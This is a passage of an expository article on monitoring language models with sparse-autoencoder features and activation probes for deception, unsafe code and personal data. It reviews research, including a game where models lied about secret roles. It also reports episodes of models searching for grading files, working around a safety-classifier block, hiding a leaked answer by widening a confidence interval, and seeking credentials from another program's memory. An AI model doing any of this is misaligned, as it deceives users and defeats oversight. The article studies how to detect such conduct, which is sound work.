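| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

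Most of these scores on new kinds of lie are close to chance or below it, so their similarity mainly shows that both detectors failed. The right-hand columns, where the probes had suitable training data, are more informative. There, features kept nearly all of the signal a linear classifier could find in the raw state. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether the small differences were statistically significant.

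### Where features did better

Several results that favour SAE probes come from comparisons in which the SAE probe uses the whole text and the raw probe uses only its last token. An early example is Anthropic's October 2024 note *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, on detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues describe its result as a slight advantage for features. The method took each feature's maximum over all tokens (max-pooling) before training the classifier.

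In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this method at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 features, and the SAE probes used the 1,000 that differed most between the two classes. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, identify wrong answers to factual questions, and classify the sentiment of film reviews.

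Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat raw last-token probes when the training and test data were similar. The exception was sentiment classification when training data was scarce, probably because the last token already summarised the review and the other tokens added noise. Max-pooling the raw hidden states made raw probes worse, which makes sense because each number in a hidden state mixes many concepts. Taking the maximum of each number separately produces a vector that may not resemble any token's state. A feature's maximum, however, shows how strongly its concept appeared anywhere in the text.

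Better ways to give a raw probe the whole text include scoring every token and pooling the scores, and using an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. According to Smith and colleagues, max-pooled features in the study of 113 datasets sometimes beat single-token raw probes but didn't consistently beat attention probes. The advantage in the OpenAI study may therefore come largely from reading more tokens.

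With limited training data, Tillman and Mossing got their best results from prompted probing. They put the passage in a new prompt with a question about it, such as whether it contains violence, and applied a raw probe to the last token before the answer. This generalised well, while SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary raw probes in two of the four tests that changed the language or conversation format. Combining prompting with SAE features added little.

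Prompted probing needs an extra pass over the text at every check, which is a drawback for live monitoring. It also asks the model about its own output, and Tillman and Mossing warn that a deceptive model might recognise the question and conceal its behaviour. They recommend prompted probing when there is computing time to spare and SAE probes otherwise.

The comparison by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* has the same imbalance. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens, then recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Classifiers trained on these yes-or-no values achieved F1 scores above 0.8 on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text, and outperformed probes on the last token's raw hidden state. The result shows that such simple feature values can work well, but not that a hidden state contains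 less usable information than its features.

The strongest evidence in favour of SAE features comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. The probes had to learn from synthetic messages, to protect users, and then work on real ones. The probes on SAE features and the probes on raw activations both classified every token, so they read the same positions.

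The SAE probes found more of the personal data than the raw probes and lost less performance on real messages. They also beat attention probes. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. Raw probes did better on English-only data from the training distribution. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when a detection had to mark exactly the right tokens, and beat them when it only had to cover half of the item.

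Goodfire sells interpretability technology, so it has a commercial interest in this result, though it does report the cases in which its method lost. Its most striking figures, an F1 score of 96% against 51%, compare the SAE probe with prompting the same Llama model, so they don't show how features compare with raw states. The monitored model was also a "sidecar", a separate Llama 3.1 8B that read the messages alongside Rakuten's main model. The result supports using features to classify text, but the study didn't test whether they reveal what a model is doing while it writes.

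Features may be unusually good at detecting personal data, because names and phone numbers are concrete and an autoencoder could easily have features for them. Smith and colleagues note that SAE probes in the 113-dataset study also did better on simple tasks with one highly relevant feature. Goodfire suggests other reasons, including the large amount of Japanese text, the size of the change from synthetic to real data, and the use of an autoencoder with only 32,768 features, which may have split concepts less.

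### Can an SAE probe beat a raw probe?

The best possible classifier on the raw hidden state must be at least as good as the best possible classifier on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The features are calculated from the hidden state, so they contain no information that the state lacks. Anyone with the raw state could run the encoder and then apply the same SAE probe.

For linear probes, the argument is exact if the features have no threshold. A weighted sum of encoder scores, with weights *a*ᵢ, is just another linear function of the hidden state:

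$$\sum_i a_i (w_i \cdot x + b_i) = \Big(\sum_i a_i w_i\Big) \cdot x + \text{constant}$$

A raw probe could learn the same direction directly. With ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, however, the equation no longer holds, and a linear SAE probe can separate cases that a linear raw probe can't. Suppose that a behaviour is present when some quantity *u* in the hidden state is 3 or −3, and absent when it is 0. No linear function of *u* ranks both 3 and −3 above 0. But two SAE features, ReLU(*u* − 1) and ReLU(−*u* − 1), add up to 2 when *u* is 3 or −3, and to 0 when *u* is 0. A nonlinear classifier on the raw state could learn the same rule.

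When training data is limited, a probe restricted to 16 features may generalise better than one trained on the full hidden state, even though it has less information, if those features represent the right concepts. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can almost always fit any set of labels on 1,024 examples, including random ones. A probe with only 16 inputs is much less able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

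Goodfire's results are consistent with this reply, but its SAE probes used random forests, which are nonlinear, so the results don't test the linear version. Most of the other evidence goes against it. The study of 113 datasets looked for an advantage with scarce data, wrong labels and changed texts, and found none on average. In the harmful-intent experiment, the restricted probes generalised worse than the raw one. Restriction helps only if the right features exist and the training data lead the probe to select them. Absorption and low sensitivity make it uncertain that the right features exist, and the living-room example shows how training data can lead a probe to select the wrong ones.

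A raw probe is therefore the sensible starting point for a known behaviour with labelled examples. A developer who wants to use features instead should compare both detectors on text like that in live use, with the same tokens and the same limit on false alarms.

### Detecting with a probe and describing with features

A monitor can use one method to raise an alarm and another to describe it. In Rahman's two-stage design, InterpGuard, a raw probe flags prompts, with a reported AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. The program runs the autoencoder only on flagged prompts, then lists the ten most active features and looks up their labels on Neuronpedia.

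Running the full encoder only on prompts that a probe has flagged avoids relying on features for detection. It also saves computing time: if the probe flags 1% of prompts, the encoder skips the other 99%. The program must either keep the hidden states until the probe's result is available or process the flagged text again.

The ten most active features describe the hidden state, but they may have little to do with why the probe raised the alarm. If the probe is linear, a program can calculate each feature's contribution to its score:

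$$v \cdot x = v \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\,(v \cdot d_j) + v \cdot \varepsilon$$

In an invented example, the score is 6 after subtracting the constant first term:

| Part of the hidden state | Activation | Effect per unit on the probe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fiction" | 12 | −0.05 | −0.6 |
| "Weapons" | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| "Instructions" | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All other features | | | 0.3 |
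| Reconstruction error | | | 2.5 |

Ranking features by activation puts "fiction" first, although that feature lowered the score. Ranking by contribution puts "weapons" first and shows that more than 40% of the score came from the reconstruction error, which has no label. That percentage is worth showing to a reviewer, because the harmful-intent experiment suggests that the reconstruction error can contain useful information. The calculation still depends on the labels being right.

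Rahman supports the second stage by claiming that 98% of harmful prompts have safety concepts among their ten most active features. The project page gives no corresponding rate for harmless prompts, so the figure doesn't show that the features help tell the two apart. Suppose the probe flags 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. If safety concepts appear for 98 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones, 91% of the prompts with such concepts are harmful. If they appear for 90 of the harmless ones, the share is 52%, barely above the 50% for all flagged prompts.

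A high match rate on harmless prompts is quite possible, because any of the ten features can produce a match. If each label independently had a 32% chance of counting as a safety concept, 98% of prompts would have at least one match. A broad definition of "safety concept" that includes crime, illness, conflict and computer security could get close to that on some kinds of text.

The harmless comparison should also include prompts that the probe flagged by mistake, since the second stage has to explain those. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process may trigger the probe and also activate features for violence, whose labels would then make the false alarm look more convincing. Repeating the count with labels shuffled between features would show how much of the 98% comes from the definition of a safety concept alone.

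## What features labelled deception or unsafe show

We can conclude very little from a "deception" label on a flagged reply, because the word covers several things that a hidden state might represent. Suppose an AI assistant sells used cars and can read a repair record showing that one of the cars was in a crash. A feature with this label could represent lying as a topic, a false statement, the model's knowledge that it is writing something false, or an aim to make the buyer believe something false. The table shows where each kind of feature should be active.

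| What the assistant does | Lying as a topic | A false statement | Knowingly writing a falsehood | Aiming to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately summarises a news story about a dishonest dealer | Active | | | |
| Reads an advert that denies the crash | | Active | | |
| Writes a dishonest dealer's denial for a staff training exercise, as asked | Active | Active | Active | |
| Tells the buyer that the car was never in a crash | | Active | Active | Active |
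| Tells the buyer that the current owner reports no crashes, which is true but hides an earlier one | | | | Active |

If a feature is as active in the training exercise as in the real denial, it can't represent an aim to mislead, because the people who asked for the line in the exercise know it is false. None of these features can detect honest mistakes. If the repair record is missing and the assistant denies the crash, its hidden state may contain nothing that marks the denial as false.

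A feature that is active only when the assistant misleads the buyer might represent recognition that the words are misleading without having influenced them. To test whether the assistant is trying to deceive the buyer, a developer can change whether the denial would work, for instance by telling the assistant that the buyer has already read the repair record. If the denials stop, the assistant was probably making them partly to give the buyer a false belief. If the feature is also active before the denial begins, and suppressing it makes the assistant mention the crash, that is some evidence that the feature contributed to the denial.

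In Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues distinguished knowing about lies from lying, and stated that their work didn't show any feature to be useful for safety. They also described a case in which a search for deception labels would have missed the most useful feature. When they asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do, it replied that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

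### Lies in a game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for deception-labelled features in a setting where anyone can check whether the model lied. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have secret roles and a minority wins by getting its hidden leader elected. The model receives an invented transcript of five rounds, then joins in the sixth as the Fascist Leader and a candidate for president. Two other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon anyone who breaks them. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

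All 38 models that the researchers tested lied at least once. All six models tested on a version with snails and slugs in place of the political parties also lied. But each model played only 2 to 30 times, and two lies in two games are compatible with a true lying rate as low as 16%. The researchers also lost the records of some games when a chat service closed. They acknowledge that the results can't show how often models would lie without being told to play ruthlessly, as the prompt instructed.

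To read features during these lies, DeLeeuw and colleagues used a Gemma 2 model with Gemma Scope autoencoders of about 16,000 features. Four features with apparently relevant labels stayed inactive in most of the deceptive examples:

- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

Only feature 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Every player in this game has a secret role, and the researchers don't report how active the feature was when a player told the truth, so it may have represented secrecy as a topic rather than deception.

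The result for the four inactive features is also hard to assess. The paper gives no activation rates, and its appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged". This may mean that a keyword search kept finding them, but it could also contradict the main text. The full prompt describes the game as one of trust and deception and discusses a law against deceptive speeches. A feature for deception as a topic should therefore have been active somewhere in the prompt, even if it was inactive during the lie. Without readings for each token, we can't tell whether these features were inactive there too.

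The same features were inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its manager. Gemma was only reading GPT-4's lie, so Gemma's features can't show what happened inside GPT-4.

The researchers then tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's interface. They tested more than 100 features, chosen by hand for labels about deception, lying, identity, scheming and similar subjects. The settings ran from −1, which suppresses a feature, to +1, which strengthens it as far as the interface allows. Suppressing a single deception feature never produced an honest answer. The model lied whether the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

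There were exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it made the model much less coherent. Strengthening the feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" to the maximum could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. Strengthening "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced confessions full of guilt, an effect that would be hard to predict from the label.

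This is decent evidence that a deception label doesn't identify a feature that controls whether the model lies. It is weaker evidence about detection, since a feature can activate when the model lies without influencing the answer. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that features for strategic deception may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them breaks the model's ability to play.

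### The insider-trading comparison

In the same paper, DeLeeuw and colleagues report that features worked better on insider trading. They wrote 149 prompts that invited a Llama 70B model to trade on inside information. They sorted the replies into those that executed a trade, those that found a trade without executing it, and all others, which they counted as refusals. They then averaged each feature's activation over the replies that traded and over the refusals, and ranked features by the difference. The two groups also formed separate clusters in two-dimensional plots of the activations.

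Judging by their labels, the top features could separate the groups by recognising the text of a trading order, which is a simpler explanation than ethics. The labels were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A reply that places an order contains quantities and trading commands, and a refusal is more likely to discuss regulations.

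The features also had to detect different things. In the game, they had to detect whether the model lied about its role, but here they had to detect whether it made a trade, even though a model can trade illegally and admit it. A fairer test would compare illegal trades with legal ones in the same format, and then honest reports of an illegal trade with dishonest ones.

With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some large differences will appear by chance. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't test their selected features on new prompts, and they call their findings preliminary. The contrast between the two settings is too weak to show that autoencoders suit compliance monitoring better than lie detection.

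### A classifier on 1,598 deception-related features

Many labelled features used together may detect deception where a single feature fails. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a classifier on 1,598 autoencoder features whose labels matched a list of deception-related keywords. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each containing background information for an assistant, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the deceptive one says everything has been normal.

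For each answer, the researchers computed every selected feature's maximum, minimum and mean activation, then trained a logistic regression on these values. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a logistic regression on the raw hidden state of the answer's last token. The hidden-state regression was also better when both were trained on only 300 labelled examples, although the features had been preselected for relevance.

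The paper's result for deception-labelled features is in a separate comparison in the appendix. The main ROC curve, which plots the share of lies caught against the false-positive rate, is for the raw probe, so it isn't evidence for those features. The probe catches most lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

An AUROC of 0.903 is still far above chance, so the selected features carry useful information about these answers. But the keywords were broad, including "trust", "loyal", "evidence", "witness" and "juggle" as well as "lying" and "deceive". Cundy and Gleave don't report how well 1,598 randomly chosen features would do, so it is unknown how much the deception labels contribute.

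The classifier may also have learned differences in tone. In several published examples, the truthful answer admits a problem while the deceptive one is reassuring, so features that respond to bad news could help separate them. One check on the raw probe has the same problem. Cundy and Gleave took a false answer saying that auditors had verified a company's achievements and made it true by changing the claim to "have not been independently verified". The estimated probability of a lie fell from almost 1 to almost 0, but the edit had also turned good news into bad. It would help to include cases where the truth is reassuring and the lie is alarming.

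Cundy and Gleave call an answer deceptive if it is directly contradicted by the earlier conversation. This definition makes the labels easy to check but doesn't require an intent to mislead. Other language models wrote the answers in DolusChat, and Llama 3.1 8B only processed them, so the detector learned to recognise text that meets this definition, not any intent to deceive in Llama itself. Poor transfer between kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B is another reason not to treat one such detector as a general test for deception. Training a model against a detector can also weaken it.

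### Features active during Claude's misconduct

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives examples from a model acting on its own, which neither the game nor DolusChat provides. The examples come from early versions of the model, and Anthropic's training monitor supplied some of them. Because Anthropic selected them after finding notable behaviour, they can't show how often a feature's alarm is correct.

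In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. It eventually found files with the grading criteria. A reviewer would want to know about this search, which is visible in the commands. The commands don't show manipulation, though, because the model hadn't yet misled anyone or altered a score. The feature was useful for finding the episode, but its label describes the model's behavior poorly.

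In another case, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the training setup left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction it represented as moral could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere.

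That concern is reasonable, but the activation doesn't show that the model felt guilty or even judged the action wrong. The feature might activate whenever someone gets around an apparent restriction. Comparing the episode with one where the instructions explicitly permit emptying the files would help distinguish these explanations.

In a third episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag into a script. A "policy violation" feature was active both during the original attempt and when the model agreed that the block was right. The model then planned to work around the block by leaving the flag out of the script but providing a place for the user to add it later, with a comment explaining how. While it wrote the comment, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of these.

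Text generated from the hidden states at the point when the classifier first blocked the model gave a more favourable account. It described the task as legitimately needing the flag and leaving the decision to the user as the right choice. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the circumvention of a check, but not as evidence that the model considered this wrong. The features and the text also come from different moments, so the model's representation of the situation may have changed in between. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

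### Turning a hidden state into a sentence

The text in that episode came from an activation verbalizer, a language model that receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a second copy of the model tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original. The description takes the place of the list of features in an ordinary autoencoder.

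A verbalizer's description can cover things that have no feature, and it relates them to one another in a sentence. In one test, investigators had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. An investigator with verbalizers but without the relevant training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for one with other interpretability tools but no verbalizers.

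The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic gives an example in which a verbalizer's description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check an invented account of the model's reasoning in the same way. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the hidden state, which a description can do even if some of its details are wrong. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

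Agreement between a verbalizer and a feature is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent sources of evidence, because both may use the same hidden state and the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model that produced it. They can also disagree on apparently simple questions. In the Mythos tests, a probe for whether the model thought it was in an evaluation correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions. Verbalizers are also too slow to run on every token during generation, because they write hundreds of tokens for each hidden state.

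### Recognition after the act

The timing of a feature's activation can help distinguish an intention to deceive from later recognition of a deception. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to deceive.

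Researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph, which maps how features contribute to one another and to the output. The model had already computed 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, this earlier result outweighed the tool's number. This explains the false report without assuming any intent to mislead.

Deception-related features were active on tokens after the model had reported 491, and a verbalizer also described the response as deceptive at that point. When researchers let the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as "are you sure the output is 491?". Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the discrepancy only after creating it. A monitor could correctly have flagged the report, but it would have been a mistake to infer that the model had planned to deceive the user.

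An episode from the Mythos card gives much better evidence of an aim. The model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval, the range of uncertainty around the number, so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. It wrote in its reasoning that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

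Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during this reasoning. Their activity is consistent with concealment, but the written plan and the altered interval would support that charge even without the features. No worrying features were active during the original search, which Anthropic treats as a sign that the leak was accidental, and the unrelated debugging task also supports this. The inactive features add little evidence unless Anthropic knows how reliably they would activate during a deliberate search.

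### When more "unsafe code" led to fewer unsafe acts

If a feature represented an intention to do something unsafe, strengthening it should make the unsafe act more likely. An unsafe-code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet behaved roughly this way. When Templeton and colleagues raised it to five times its maximum activation, the model produced code that could write past the end of a block of memory, a common security flaw that the unmodified model's code didn't have.

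A feature with a similar label had a different effect in Mythos. A user asked the model to fix a bug and publish the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then looked for credentials it wasn't supposed to have and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals and peaked when the model proposed reading that memory.

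When Anthropic moderately strengthened this feature, the model searched for credentials less often. In many of these runs it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searches, but the model didn't refuse. It used ordinary methods and didn't consider reading the other program's memory.

In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature made the bad action more common, while strengthening it further produced refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the content of the unsafe action and something negative about it, so a small increase could make the model more likely to consider the action, while a large one could trigger a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature support this explanation, since they all represent intense negative emotions such as disgust and rage. However, the similarity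 was weak, with a cosine of 0.13 for the closest three.

A high "unsafe and risky code" reading could therefore mean either that the model is committing an unsafe act or that it is about to refuse one. Steering adds the direction at every token, so it may not reproduce what happens when the feature activates naturally. But the experiment shows that a higher activation doesn't always mean a stronger intention to act. A developer would have to measure how often high readings precede the act and how often a refusal.

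The card gives another example of misleading labels. Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, using emotion directions it had built from contrasting stories. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps, so someone watching only for alarming emotions would have missed this pattern.

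### Deception features and claims of experience

The meaning of a deception feature matters even more when nobody can check the statement it supposedly affects. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) found that prompts asking models to focus on their own processing often led them to claim that they had experiences. In Llama 3.3 70B, suppressing features labelled as deception or role-play made these claims more common, and strengthening those features made the claims rarer.

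If suppressing deception features makes a model more honest, the result suggests that its usual denials of experience are less honest than its claims to have it. Many people would have expected the opposite, because a claim of experience could easily be role-play. The paper uses the features' labels to argue that the claims aren't merely a performance, but it doesn't present the result as proof of consciousness.

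That argument requires the features to control honesty, which their labels alone don't establish. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered the same language model with deception-labelled features and mostly failed to change whether it lied. Berg and colleagues reply that suppressing their features also improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This is useful evidence that the features are linked to accuracy, but a feature for fiction or imitation could affect whether the model repeats a popular myth without controlling whether it reports its own state honestly.

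Another objection is that developers often train models to deny having experiences, and the steering may simply weaken that training. Berg and colleagues tested whether the same steering also made models produce other content that safety training discourages, and found no general effect. That makes a broad loss of safety training less likely, but the steering could still weaken trained statements about being an AI or make models more likely to agree with the prompt's suggestion.

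Researchers could test the honesty explanation more directly by writing similar prompts to which they know the correct answers, such as whether the model can see the user's face or remember a conversation from yesterday. If suppressing the features made the model falsely claim these abilities more often, the steering would be increasing self-attribution rather than honesty. Researchers should also steer with random directions for comparison.

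An honest model could still be wrong about whether it has experiences, because it may lack accurate information about itself. Its beliefs about itself may come from human writing about minds and machines. Templeton and colleagues found that asking Claude simple questions about itself activated features for consciousness, emotions, entrapment and ghosts, but they warned that this doesn't imply the model is conscious. The same caution applies to an experiment that uses deception features to decide which of the model's answers to believe.

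### What an alert can say

An alert should keep the measurement separate from the facts of the conversation. For the used-car assistant, it might read:

> Feature 20417, which a language model labelled "deception", reached 12.1 while the assistant wrote "never been in an accident". The repair record available to the assistant lists a crash in March. The feature's maximum exceeds 8.5 in 1% of ordinary replies.

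The numbers are invented, but a reviewer could check each of these sentences. "The model is lying" would combine a reading, a label, a factual comparison and a judgement about purpose, and would hide which of them the monitor had established. Stronger wording needs further evidence:

| Evidence | Wording it can justify |
|---|---|
| The feature passed its threshold | "A feature labelled 'deception' was unusually active while the assistant wrote this sentence." |
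| People have reviewed earlier alarms from the same feature | "Of this feature's last 200 alarms, 22 involved a misleading reply." |
| The assistant's own information contradicts its answer | "The assistant denied a crash that appears in its repair record." |
| The assistant's written reasoning gives a purpose, or its denials stop when they could no longer work | "The assistant probably denied the crash to make the buyer believe that the car was undamaged." |
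| Suppressing the feature changes the answer, and suppressing random directions doesn't | "This feature contributed to the denial in this conversation." |

The rows are not successive steps. A repair record can show that a denial is false even if no feature was active, and a steering result does not show whether the buyer was misled. An alert for "unsafe and risky code" should also state whether the model carried out the action, refused or did neither, because the reading alone cannot distinguish these cases.

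The log needs equally careful wording when no feature passes its threshold. Most people will read "No deception detected" as a finding that the reply was honest. The log can instead record that none of the 20 watched features passed its threshold, and that in tests these features flagged, for example, 60 of 100 known misleading replies. If nobody has run such a test, the monitor's miss rate should be recorded as unknown.
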